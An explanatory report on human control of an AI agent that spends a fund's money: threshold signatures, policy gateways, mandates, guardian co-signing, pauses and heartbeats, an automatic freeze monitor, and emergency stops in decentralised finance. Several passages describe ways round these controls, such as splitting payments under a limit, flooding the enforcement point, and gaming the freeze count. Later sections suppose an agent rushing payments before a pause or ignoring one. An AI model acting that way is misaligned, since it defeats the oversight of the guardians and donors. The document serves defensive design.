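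As a toy example, suppose a signature is the key times a number that stands for the message. For message 5, the signature should be 7 × 5 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. The holder of share 1 computes 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, which is 15 modulo 17. The holder of share 2 computes −13 × 5 = −65, which is 3 modulo 17. The results add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17, the correct signature, and neither holder has seen the key. This scheme would be useless in practice, because anyone could divide the signature by 5 and get the key. Real protocols use operations that are impractical to reverse, and they mask each holder's contribution with random numbers.

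In a design for institutions on the Ethereum project's website, IPTF has the holders generate their shares jointly, so that none of them ever has the full key, even at the start. They can also refresh the shares later without changing the public key. In the small example, they could add the line 5x, which equals 0 at x = 0, to get new shares of 15, 6 and 14. The first two still give 2 × 15 − 6 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. An old share of 10 combined with a new share of 6 gives 14, which is wrong. A refresh therefore makes one lost or stolen share useless, but two people who both kept their old shares could still sign.

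Threshold signing checks only that enough key shares were used, not how large a payment is or whether the charter allows it, so the payment must be checked before the holders sign. In IPTF's design, a policy engine does this by comparing each request with spending limits, permitted destinations and the approvals that each role must give. The finished signature looks like any other, so an outsider cannot tell which guardians took part. The holders therefore need their own log, and IPTF's design includes one that records attempts, approvals and denials.

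A designer can split the key twice to make the fund agent's signature mandatory, which a plain threshold would not do. If the secret is 7, the designer can split it into 4 and 3, give the agent the 4, and share the 3 among the guardians as points on a separate line. Every signature then needs the agent and two guardians. The agent would need a separate account, with its own key and a small balance, for payments up to $10,000.

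Companies already sell related services. Cobo, for example, offers a cryptocurrency wallet for AI agents in which separate parties hold shares of the key, and all the parties in a group must cooperate to sign. Cobo says it cannot act without the customer's share. An outside company that co-signs this way is close to being a guardian. But when every holder must sign, one missing share stops all payments until someone restores it. The fund avoids this problem by requiring only two of its three guardians to sign.

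Some products split or protect a key without using threshold signing. Agentokratia (2026), which makes agent wallets, reports that its competitor Privy combines secret sharing with secure hardware, and that Coinbase's product relies on secure hardware alone. Agentokratia's founder wrote the comparison and advises readers to assume bias. Customers of a hardware-based wallet have to trust the hardware and whoever controls the software on it, while customers of a threshold-signing wallet have to trust that any key holders who conspire will be too few to sign.

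### A gateway that keeps the credentials

A policy gateway is a server that holds the bank password or payment key and carries out the agent's requests when the server's rules allow them. It doesn't need a blockchain, and it can control actions other than payments, such as deleting records or publishing software.

The payment company Stripe already offers businesses one such gateway. *Set up two-party approvals* explains how a business can require a second person's approval for sensitive actions. The business can give its agent a credential that identifies its requests as coming from an agent. If the agent then tries to send money out, Stripe's default rules hold the payment and create an approval request. A designated reviewer can approve or deny the request. If it is approved, the payment goes through automatically. The request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days.

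Rules can depend on how many requests arrive in a given period as well as on the amount. With a rule based only on the amount, the fund's agent could avoid its co-signers by splitting the clinic's $50,000 into five payments of $10,000. If the gateway also required approval for every payment after the second in a week, the agent could send only $20,000 of that money that week without approval.

Stripe's reviewers, however, belong to the business's own team, so they are not guardians. One reviewer's approval is enough, and administrators can change or delete the rules, including the default ones, at any time. A gateway restrains the operator only if someone else administers it. The fund's bank could run the gateway under a contract that requires the guardians' consent to any change in the rules, though everyone would then have to trust the bank.

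A gateway can also require two signatures without splitting a key. Privy lets a developer create a wallet that requires both the user and the developer's server to sign every request. Neither the server nor someone who takes over the user's account can move the money alone.

Some facts are better confirmed by someone other than a guardian. The health ministry, for example, knows whether a clinic has a licence, while a guardian may not. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gateway that collects such facts from independent sources. Like a pharmacist checking a prescription, the gateway requires valid evidence but doesn't supervise the reasoning behind the request. The agent declares what it wants to do, and the gateway gives it a random identifier and a list of facts to prove. The agent takes the identifier to each source, which checks one fact and returns a signed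 statement with an expiry time. The agent can deliver these statements but can't forge them. The gateway checks that every required statement is present, validly signed, unexpired and marked with the right identifier. It then applies a fixed rule and either acts or gives the agent narrow permission to do so.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent tries to release new software. The gateway allows the release only if the automated tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved, no comments remain unresolved, and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. In the clinic's case, the health ministry could confirm the licence, the clinic's bank could confirm the name on the account, and the guardians could judge whether a cold store is a good use of $50,000.

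The proposal comes with a proof-of-concept program, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges its limits. The gateway can confirm that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. It also cannot detect an agent pursuing a harmful goal through individually legitimate steps. Collecting several statements takes time, so the method suits large payments better than routine ones.

| | Smart contract | Threshold signing | Policy gateway |
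|---|---|---|---|
| What applies the rule | A program on a blockchain | The holders' own software | A server |
| Who can see who signed | Anyone who reads the blockchain | Whoever has the holders' log | Whoever has the server's records |
| What it can control | Money and actions on that blockchain | Anything that accepts a digital signature | Bank payments and most other actions |
| Who could get round it | Owners who can change the account, or a faulty module | Enough holders to sign | An administrator |

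A fund that pays clinics from an ordinary bank account has little choice but to use a gateway. It can still ask each guardian for a separate digital signature, so the guardians and donors can later check whether the gateway followed the rules.

### Wallets and standards built for agents

The prototype wallet *Guardian* combines threshold signing with a policy check. It splits its key between the agent, an automated governor and a human "sovereign", and each pair of signers has a different kind of authority: normal operation, manual override or emergency bypass. In normal operation, the agent requests a payment and the governor adds its share only if the payment passes the policy checks. The names of the other two modes suggest that the human and the governor can override the agent, and that the human and the agent can bypass the governor in an emergency.

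In tests on a single machine, the cryptography added little delay. Creating the key took one second, with some calculations done in advance, and checking the policy added less than two milliseconds to each signature. Signing between organisations would take longer, but any wait for human approval would probably be much longer.

*Guardian* doesn't give an outsider a veto. Agentokratia's *The Financial OS for the Agent Economy* (2026) tells customers that they hold all three shares, that they can override any limit from a dashboard, and that "nobody can freeze your wallet". This protects the owner from the wallet's supplier, but donors who want to restrain the owner would need someone else to hold a share.

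*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a release rule much closer to the fund's. It applies when a person's assistant agent hires another agent for a job that involves the person's money, and the person takes out insurance against loss. The money is released only if the assistant approves and either the person or the underwriter insuring the job also approves. This is a 2-of-3 rule in which the assistant must be one of the signers, whereas the two humans in Safe's example can pay without the agent.

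In the running example, a man named Andy tells his assistant to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The exchange service asks for a $2 fee, and both sides sign the hash of the agreement. An underwriter offers cover for 20 cents and requires the service to put up $1 as security. Once Andy pays for the cover and the service deposits the $1, the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10. The service gets its fee only when an evaluator confirms the exchange. If something covered by the policy goes wrong, the underwriter reimburses Andy up to a limit.

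The underwriter is an outsider who can approve a payment but cannot start one. It loses money if it approves a bad payment, so it has a reason to look carefully. But Andy and his assistant can also approve the payment without the underwriter, and Andy can decline the cover and sign a statement that he accepts the risk, so the underwriter cannot veto a payment he wants. Hua and colleagues tested the scheme in a market simulation, which cannot show how well real underwriters would spot bad payments.

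Two Ethereum standards proposed in March 2026 define common interfaces for agents' wallets, and both leave the owner in full control. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), which has final status, lets the owner register a policy for an agent. The policy lists permitted actions and contracts, a maximum per transaction, an optional daily limit, and start and end dates. The agent must sign each action, and its signature covers the destination, the amount, any attached data, an expiry time, a single-use number, and the policy's hash.

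The standard gives outsiders one indirect way to stop an agent. Before acting, the wallet must look up the agent's risk score under a companion standard and refuse to act if the score is above the owner's limit. Whoever produces the scores can therefore block an agent, but they rate the agent in general rather than each payment. The owner sets the limit and can revoke the policy. Cronian and Johnson want users to have the final say, and they warn designers against "unaccountable intermediation". An owner could make the same criticism of guardians.

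The draft standard *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) gives the agent a separate wallet so that its mistakes cannot affect the owner's main account. The agent's key works only during a set period, and the owner can attach "checkers", contracts that inspect each transaction before and after it runs. A checker could require two guardians to approve large payments. But the owner can withdraw everything or run any transaction through a separate route that bypasses the checkers, and Kim recommends keeping that route open. Guardians could therefore restrain the agent, but not an operator who owns the wallet.

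### Signed mandates

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do, which the agent shows to whoever has to act on it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for shopping. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay. The alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, announced in April 2026 that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a related system from Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

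AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes open mandates, which set limits, from closed mandates, which cover a single purchase. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign closed mandates for it on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software must control without a language model. If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance, with limits such as a budget and a list of acceptable products. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

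The closed payment mandate contains the hash of a checkout document that the merchant has signed, so it works for only one purchase. An open mandate is riskier because it could fit many purchases. AP2 recommends that it last only as long as the task needs, and forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one. But AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so payment companies would be wise to keep their own record of which mandates agents have used.

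These mandates express the user's consent, but the same forms could express a guardian's consent. Two guardians could sign a closed mandate for the clinic's $50,000, while an open mandate would cover grants of up to $10,000. The open mandate would save the guardians time, but they would no longer look at each of the smaller grants. A limit such as "licensed clinics in this district" would also admit a sham clinic that had obtained a licence.

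*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) applies mandates to the other services that agents use, such as code repositories and cloud computing. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, a credential unlocked with a fingerprint or a phone's PIN. The mandate specifies the agent's credential, the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can only be narrower.

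When an action needs fresh approval, a separate program sends the person a summary of that exact action, and their approval signs its hash. The service checks the approval before giving the agent access. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the language model cannot substitute a different one. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so nobody has measured how well it works or whether people read the summaries.

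*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a simple way to record joint approval without threshold signing. One person signs a token stating what they authorise. A second person signs another token that refers to the first, and anyone with their public keys can verify both. But *HDP* only records approval, so an agent with the bank password could still pay without it, and nobody would discover this until they checked. Even such records are rare. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

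### What exactly does a guardian sign?

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use relied on some form of approval before acting. Under the two-part test they propose, an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent still cannot produce the approval, and the approval is tied to the exact action that follows. They conclude that most approval steps in use fail one part of this test, and that a gateway built to pass both parts performs much better in experiments, though not perfectly.

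European payment rules already require something similar. As Kodathala and colleagues describe them, the code a customer uses to approve a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A code that approves paying a plumber €200 therefore can't be used to pay the plumber €2,000 or to pay anyone else.

The amount and payee are enough for a simple bank transfer, but an email can also have copied recipients and attachments, and a blockchain transaction can carry instructions for another program. The guardian's signature should cover every detail that affects the result, including which account the money comes from. Safe does this by hashing the transaction details together with the account's address and the blockchain network's number, so an approval for one account can't be used for another.

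A complete signature still offers little protection if the guardian sees a false description. The agent may explain why it wants to pay the clinic, but the approval app should take the payee and amount directly from the request the guardian is about to sign. It should show the agent's explanation separately and label it as such. OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security company, provides a tool that lets a Safe owner recalculate a transaction's hash and compare it with the one on their signing device. A match shows that the device is about to sign that transaction, but the owner still has to check that its details are right.

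Each approval should also work only once. Without a request number, someone could reuse the guardians' signatures for the clinic's $50,000 to send the clinic another $50,000. The enforcement point has to mark the number as used in the same step as it makes the payment, or two copies that arrive together could both pass the check. If a network fault makes the agent submit the same request twice, the enforcement point should report the original's outcome and not pay again.

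An expiry date prevents someone from using a forgotten approval months later, but the facts can change within a few days. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes that an approval should lapse whenever the relevant facts change. In its example, someone approves the payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the supplier. The approval no longer allows the payment, even though the amount and payee are the same.

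The fund's time lock makes this more important, because a clinic could lose its licence between the guardians' approval on Monday and the payment on Tuesday. The enforcement point could confirm the licence with the health ministry again just before sending the money. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends such a late check for facts that can change suddenly.

The designer has to decide which changes cancel an approval. A new bank account or a lost licence should cancel it, but a small drop in the fund's balance should not, because the agent makes small payments all the time and the guardians would have to keep signing again for the same cold store.

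## How does a pause work, and how well have pauses worked?

Only a pause can interrupt the fund's small payments, which need no co-signature. A thief who stole the agent's key could send himself $10,000 every ten minutes, or $60,000 an hour, and empty the account in under 17 hours.

To pause the agent, a guardian signs a short message and sends it to the enforcement point. The agent doesn't have to agree, or even be working properly.

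### A stop signal or a heartbeat?

A message of this kind is a stop signal, which works within seconds but only if it arrives. If the guardian's internet connection is down, or the thief floods the enforcement point with junk requests, the payments continue.

With a heartbeat, the guardians regularly sign a permission, such as "payments allowed until noon on Thursday", and the enforcement point pays only while it holds a current one. If messages stop getting through, payments stop when the last permission expires. Someone who can block messages can therefore shut down an agent that relies on a heartbeat, whereas blocking a stop signal keeps the agent running.

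A heartbeat is also slower. If the guardians renew permission every day at noon and discover the theft at 1 p.m., the agent can keep running until its permission expires 23 hours later, by which time the money will be gone. Hourly renewals would limit the further loss to $60,000, but they would also cause many needless stops. If one guardian does the renewing and misses one renewal in 100, because of forgetfulness or a flat battery, hourly renewals would fail about 88 times a year, daily ones about four times a year, and weekly ones about once every two years.

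Permission lapses less often when guardians share the job of renewing it. If any two of the three guardians can renew it together, it lapses only when at least two of them fail on the same day. At the same failure rate, that happens about once in nine years if their failures are unrelated. In practice it would happen more often, because all three may be away at New Year or use the same phone network.

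The fund could use both methods, with a stop signal for speed and a weekly heartbeat in case the guardians lose contact or interest. Each permission needs an expiry date, which the enforcement point has to check against its own clock. If it relied on another clock, someone could keep the agent running by turning that clock back. A heartbeat suits work that can wait, but an agent that runs a hospital's power supply should not stop just because the guardians' phones stopped working.

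### How much should a pause stop?

A guardian who suspects one clinic can hold payments to that clinic and let the others through. If a thief has the agent's key, the guardian needs to stop all payments, but the agent can keep reading clinics' reports. If the agent is behaving strangely, say by emailing clinics to ask for favours, stopping its payments is not enough, because the fund's enforcement point controls only the bank account. The guardians would also need a way to stop the agent's email or switch off its server.

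A narrow stop affects fewer bystanders, but the guardian has to know where the trouble is and close every route to it. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) study emergency stops in decentralised finance, where financial services run on smart contracts without a bank. In one of their cases, from November 2025, Sonic Labs, which runs a blockchain, froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked ordinary transfers, but the thief signed approvals that let an unfrozen address collect the money, and got away with 78.5% of it. A hold on a sham clinic's account could fail in the same way if the clinic's owner had a second account under another name.

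A pause can also exempt harmless actions. A lending service, for example, can stop the forced sale of borrowers' collateral and still accept deposits and repayments. The fund could block new grants but keep paying nurses' wages that the guardians had already approved. The terms should list such exceptions in advance, because nobody will have time to sort safe payments from unsafe ones during a theft.

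### Who restarts the agent, and when?

The fund's 72-hour limit means a guardian who disappears cannot leave the agent stopped permanently, but the danger may last longer than the pause. If a guardian pauses the agent at 6 p.m. on the Friday of a long weekend, the pause ends at 6 p.m. on Monday, when the other two guardians may still be away and the thief may still have the key. To reduce this risk, the agent could restart with a limit of one small payment a day until two guardians restore its normal powers.

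Guardians also need a way to end a mistaken pause early. Argent lets any one guardian lift a wallet's lock, which is convenient, but a thief with one guardian's key could then cancel every pause. For the fund, a safer rule is that any two guardians can lift a pause, even if the one who ordered it objects, but the operator cannot.

The 72-hour limit has little effect if the same guardian can pause the agent again a minute later. The terms could allow each guardian one pause every 30 days, but three guardians taking turns could still stop the agent for nine days out of 30, and an honest guardian might have no pause left when a second problem appeared. One compromise is to allow each guardian a second pause within 30 days but limit it to 12 hours, which is usually long enough to reach another guardian.

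The power to pause can expire, as it did for some pools of money at Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. Elem and Talmon explain that Balancer's designers let the team pause some pools only for a fixed period, which reassured users that nobody could interfere with their money afterwards. When an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, the period had ended for one version of the pools, and the theft from them went ahead. The team could still pause a newer version, and contained the loss there after a monitoring service, Hypernative, detected the attack.

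Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only after the software has passed a specific test, such as a mathematical proof that the code does what it should or a long period in which people offered rewards for finding bugs found nothing serious. They also recommend requiring emergency councils to be reappointed regularly. An AI agent that takes on new tasks or gets a new model would keep needing new tests, so its guardians should probably keep the power to pause it as long as it has money to spend.

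### What happens to half-finished work?

A transaction on a blockchain either completes or has no effect, but an agent's task may take days and can stop in the middle. Suppose the fund's agent is sending $8,000 to each of twenty clinics, and a guardian pauses it after the twelfth payment. When the agent resumes, it has to send the other eight payments without repeating the first twelve.

Single-use request numbers do not prevent this mistake. An agent that restarts the whole job will write new requests with new numbers, and the enforcement point will accept them. Each request also needs a label for the job, such as "June grant, clinic 12", and the enforcement point should pay only once per label.

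It is safer if a pause also stops the clock on payments waiting out a time lock. The guardians approved the $50,000 cold store payment at 4 p.m. on Monday, for release 24 hours later. Suppose a guardian pauses the agent at noon on Tuesday, and the pause ends at noon on Friday. If the time lock keeps running during the pause, the payment goes out the moment the pause ends, along with every other payment that was waiting. If the clock stops, the payment goes out four hours later, at 4 p.m. on Friday, and the guardians have a last chance to look at it.

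### AgentCity's automatic freeze

Guardians may be asleep when something goes wrong. *AgentCity*, the proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has an automatic monitor stop agents and has people restart them. The monitor caps tool use, and it freezes any agent whose reasoning strays or that exchanges more than 120 messages during one task.

The monitor checks whether an agent has strayed by turning its latest output into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent the output's meaning. It compares this list with the average for the agent's last 20 completed tasks, and freezes the agent if the distance is more than two standard deviations and a second model from a different company agrees. Because this test compares an agent only with its own past, it would miss an agent that had favoured sham clinics from the beginning or had drifted towards them slowly.

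False alarms could be common. *AgentCity* puts the rate at about 2.28% per check if the distances follow a bell curve. If the checks were independent and used only one model, an agent that produced 50 outputs in a task would have a 68% chance of at least one false freeze. Requiring a second model to agree lowers that chance, but nobody has measured by how much.

A freeze also preserves evidence. It saves the material the agent was working from, its tool calls, its messages and any unfinished output, and records a hash so that nobody can alter the evidence unnoticed. A group of people called the Override Panel then reviews the case. The panel can:

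- declare a false alarm and restart the task from the beginning;
- restart it with corrected instructions;
- give the task to another agent and fine the first one's owner;
- end the whole project.

The task stays frozen until the panel decides. At least five members must take part, and anyone connected with an agent involved must stand aside. The panel has more power than guardians because it can also amend the system's constitution.

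If about three freezes occur within 20 minutes, the whole project stops. *AgentCity* acknowledges that someone could abuse this rule by deliberately triggering harmless anomalies, so it allows agents with good reputations up to six freezes and lets the panel remove false alarms from the count. The higher limit makes this attack harder, but it would also give more time to a thief who took over a trusted agent. As another safeguard, the period over which the system counts freezes doubles after each shutdown, to 40 minutes and then 80. This seems to have the opposite effect, because it is easier to cause three freezes in 40 minutes than in 20.

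AgentCity was published before its main experiments were finished, so nobody knows how often its monitor would catch a real problem. The planned tests replace the human panel with software that follows fixed rules. A malicious program running on the same machines could block the freeze, which is a reason to keep the means of stopping an agent somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Weekly signatures for AI chips

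Vitalik Buterin's January 2025 essay *d/acc* proposed a heartbeat for the hardware that runs AI. He would rather rely on legal liability, but would support the heartbeat if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was needed. The heartbeat would let people cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous, to gain time to prepare.

Under the proposal, each industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one of these bodies could stop the AI chips by not signing. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

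Each signature in effect allows all chips to run that week, because it doesn't name a particular chip. Once the three bodies publish their signatures, anyone can copy them to any chip, and they will work. A body that wanted to shut down one company would therefore have to shut down all the others too. If each chip needed its own signature, the signers could renew their friends' chips and cut off their rivals', and would soon be deciding who was allowed to develop AI.

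The three bodies could still collude by sending the signatures privately to one favoured user, such as an army, while everyone else's chips stopped. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. He sees the difficulty of making exceptions as an advantage over a legal order to shut down, because governments could gradually exempt their armed forces from a law.

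The drawback is that if one company's AI misbehaved, the signers would have to choose between doing nothing and stopping every industrial AI chip in the world. The same would be true on a smaller scale if the three guardians signed one weekly permission for twenty charitable funds. They couldn't favour one fund over another, but one stolen key could stop all twenty. A shared heartbeat makes most sense when the danger is also shared, for example when all twenty agents use the same AI model and someone finds a serious flaw in it.

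Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental stops more likely. If each body failed to sign one week in 1,000, the world's AI chips would stop by mistake about once every six years. The bodies could sign several weeks ahead to avoid this, but a deliberate stop would then take several weeks as well.

Buterin acknowledges that liability rules and the chip scheme both "have holes in them" and are "temporary stopgaps". He argues that something that takes a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, and the laptop would not need any signatures.

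### How emergency stops have worked in decentralised finance

Elem and Talmon collected 705 exploits and failures from 2016 to 2026. Ten were economic collapses that no pause could have prevented, such as those of the Terra currency and the FTX exchange. The ten collapses cost $61.8 billion. Another 94 were scams, phishing attacks and other cases where nobody could have used an emergency power. The remaining 601 were technical attacks, which cost $9.6 billion. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of these attacks, which accounted for 78% of those losses. The detailed results come from 52 cases in which Elem and Talmon could verify when the stop happened, how broad it was and who ordered it.

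They classify emergency powers by scope, meaning how much the power stops, and by authority, meaning who can use it. These are some of their examples:

| Scope | A few key holders | A council or other appointed body | A vote or community decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain halts (2022) | Poly Network validators coordinate (2021) | Ethereum reverses the DAO theft (2016) |
| One currency or asset | Tether freezes its dollar tokens | Board of the Gnosis bridge stops withdrawals (2025) | Yearn destroys stolen tokens (2025) |
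| One application | Beanstalk shuts down (2022) | Aave's Protocol Guardians can pause it | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown (since withdrawn) |
| One feature | Fei/Rari stops lending one currency (2022) | Aave's guardians can pause one market | MakerDAO restricts a currency exchange feature (2023) |
| Particular accounts | Ronin freezes a thief's accounts (2022) | Flow isolates 1,060 accounts (2025) | Sui recovers money stolen from Cetus (2025) |

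The Protocol Guardians of Aave, a lending service, are the closest match to the fund's guardians. They can pause one market or all of Aave, but their authority is time-limited and separate from the vote that governs the service.

How quickly a stop took effect depended on who could order it:

| Who ordered the stop | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
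| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" seems to mean the share of the money that people saved or recovered. For instance, the Cetus case scores 73%, and its freeze covered $162 million of the $220 million stolen.

The response times are plausible, since a few people can agree faster than a crowd, but they start at the first credible alert and so exclude the time before anyone notices an attack. In 2022, attackers took $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for a video game, and nobody noticed for six days, so faster guardians would not have helped without better monitoring.

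The success rates are much less informative. They don't show that votes work best, because the five votes were not comparable with the other cases. On Sui and on Gnosis, another blockchain, someone else had already frozen the money, and the vote only decided how to recover it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this. After a reviewer questioned the figure, they also moved two cases out of the group, which matters a lot when only five remain. Councils did better than key holders on average, but with only nine cases, the difference may reflect the kinds of attack they faced.

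Even a quick pause can come too late to prevent a large loss. In October 2024, attackers began draining Radiant Capital, a lending service, at 15:46. Its council had paused the service on every affected network by 17:40, but the attack still cost about $50 million.

### What is a faster pause worth?

Elem and Talmon offer a simple way to compare designs:

expected cost = standing cost + chance of an attack × (time to stop it × damage per hour + disruption)

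The standing cost is what people lose because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. For the fund, it would include losses from mistaken and malicious pauses.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a thief steals the agent's key and takes $60,000 an hour until the agent is paused, and that a pause causes $5,000 of disruption. If one guardian can pause the agent within 30 minutes, the expected cost of theft is 0.1 × ($30,000 + $5,000) = $3,500 a year. If two guardians have to agree and this takes 90 minutes, it is 0.1 × ($90,000 + $5,000) = $9,500. Letting one guardian act alone therefore saves an expected $6,000 a year, so the fund should allow it unless the extra mistaken or malicious pauses would cost more than that.

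The formula counts disruption as a fixed amount, however long the pause lasts. That may be reasonable for an exchange, but it's wrong for a clinic, which can easily wait an hour for its money but perhaps not three days. The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily, but some attacks on smart contracts are over in a single transaction, too fast for any person to pause. The only defence against these is to check the transaction before it takes effect. The Phylax Credible Layer, a system that Elem and Talmon describe, simulates each transaction in advance and drops any that would break a rule. Requiring a co-signature on an agent's largest payments is a slower way to check them before they take effect.

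A pause mainly protects against rare disasters. Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80% of the losses from the 601 technical attacks. Elem and Talmon say the losses follow a power law, a pattern in which a few huge events dominate, but the test they cite has a p-value below 0.001, which in the usual version of that test is evidence against a power law. The raw figures show that losses are concentrated in a few attacks, whether or not they follow a power law.

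### Do narrow stops work as well as broad ones?

Stopping one feature or a few accounts seems to have worked at least as well as stopping a whole application or network. The narrow stops saved 43.5% on average, with a median time of 90 minutes, while the broad ones saved 40.4%, with a median time of 114 minutes. With at most 52 cases, differences this small could easily be chance.

The median narrow stop saved 25.8%, and the median broad stop saved 10.0%. Both medians are far below the averages because a few very successful stops pulled the averages up, while many others saved little.

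Elem and Talmon did not measure how much each stop harmed bystanders. They assumed that broader stops do more harm, which is plausible but may not always hold, since freezing one widely used currency could hurt more people than halting a small network. The stops were also not chosen at random. People can freeze particular accounts only when they know which ones the thief is using, and such cases may be easier.

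Their evidence on public opinion is even weaker. They used software to score the tone of 271 posts on forums and social media, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly, and the average was +0.028. Twitter posts about recovering stolen money averaged +0.236, while those about emergency pauses averaged −0.128. This suggests that people like getting money back more than they like the power to pause, but the tone of a few hundred posts can't show how much trust a service loses by having that power.

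### Two freezes, on Sui and Arbitrum

In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, whose computers process its transactions, refused any from two of the thief's addresses. This froze $162 million, and everyone else could still use Sui as usual.

Refusing to process transactions was a quick, narrow stop that could not return the money to its owners, but it gave many more people time to make a slower decision. According to Elem and Talmon, Cetus asked for a vote on a software upgrade that could return the money. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and votes representing 90.9% of the stake, the currency that determines voting power, were in favour. The money went to an account that needs four of six signatures from Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

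The freeze on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, worked differently. In April 2026 attackers took $292 million from the service Kelp DAO, and about $71.1 million of it was at an address on Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's Security Council, which has emergency powers, changed a contract that connects the network to Ethereum, used the new version to freeze the money, and changed the contract back, all in one step, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The money can now move only with approval through Arbitrum's governance process.

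The council took longer than 30 minutes to act. The theft took place over a weekend, and the council froze the money late on Monday evening, US time. Index.vn's *Arbitrum acts fast* (2026) quotes council member Griff Green on the "countless hours of debates" beforehand. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that police or other investigators gave the council information about the attacker's identity. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) gives the vote as "9-12", which presumably means nine of twelve members. This part of the money was still there to freeze after the long debate because the thief had not moved it.

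The council used much more than a power to pause. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the council froze and moved the money without the attackers' private keys. It could do the same to anyone's money. The council chose to leave the final decision to a vote, but users had to rely on it to show that restraint.

On Sui, the first response needed only a refusal, and moving the money took a public vote. On Arbitrum, the council could stop the thief only by briefly rewriting the network's software. If the fund's guardians could stop the agent only by replacing its software, they would also have the power to amend it. The designer should therefore build a separate stop that does nothing else, even though guardians limited to that stop couldn't recover stolen money as Arbitrum's council did.

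### What carries over to AI agents?

The findings about people probably also apply to AI agents. One guardian can pause an exchange or an AI agent faster than a committee can. A narrow stop works only if someone has built it in advance and closed the other routes, and a guardian can't use a pause power that has expired.

Similar savings would be harder to achieve with AI agents. In most of the verified cases, the alarm was about a theft that was under way or had just happened, and anyone could see the transfers on a public record. An agent's mistakes may look like ordinary work. If the fund's agent gradually came to favour clinics that exaggerate their patient numbers, every payment would still go to a licensed clinic for a plausible purpose, so guardians might receive no alarm.

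Unlike a smart contract, an AI agent might also change its behaviour because someone could pause it, for example by hurrying payments through before the guardians wake up. An agent that can act outside the enforcement point might ignore the pause. A pause on a blockchain covers everything that goes through the paused smart contract, but an agent may also send emails, sign contracts and hire other agents. Even if the guardians froze its bank account within a minute, it might already have promised a builder $50,000.

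## Do co-signers catch the harmful actions?

A co-signature protects the fund only if the guardians refuse harmful payments. Suppose each guardian approves 40% of harmful payments and refuses 10% of good ones, the same rates as the fairly useful guardian in the off-switch example. Suppose too that the guardians' mistakes are independent of each other.

One guardian lets through 40% of the harmful payments. If two must sign, a harmful payment gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But a good payment also needs both signatures, so it is blocked 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time.

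Under the fund's 2-of-3 rule, a harmful payment gets through if all three guardians approve it or exactly two do:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%

A good payment fails only if at least two guardians refuse it:

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.001 + 0.027 = 2.8%

The last two columns of this table give the expected value of each rule when a good action is worth +10 and a harmful one −50, as before.

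| Rule | Missed harm | False vetoes | Value if 1 action in 10 is harmful | Value if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 9.40 |
| One guardian | 40% | 10% | 6.10 | 8.71 |
| 2-of-2 | 16% | 19% | 6.49 | 7.94 |
| 2-of-3 | 35.2% | 2.8% | 6.99 | 9.45 |

The 2-of-3 rule stops only slightly more harm than one guardian does, but it is better overall because it refuses far fewer good payments. The 2-of-2 rule is better when a single harmful payment would be ruinous.

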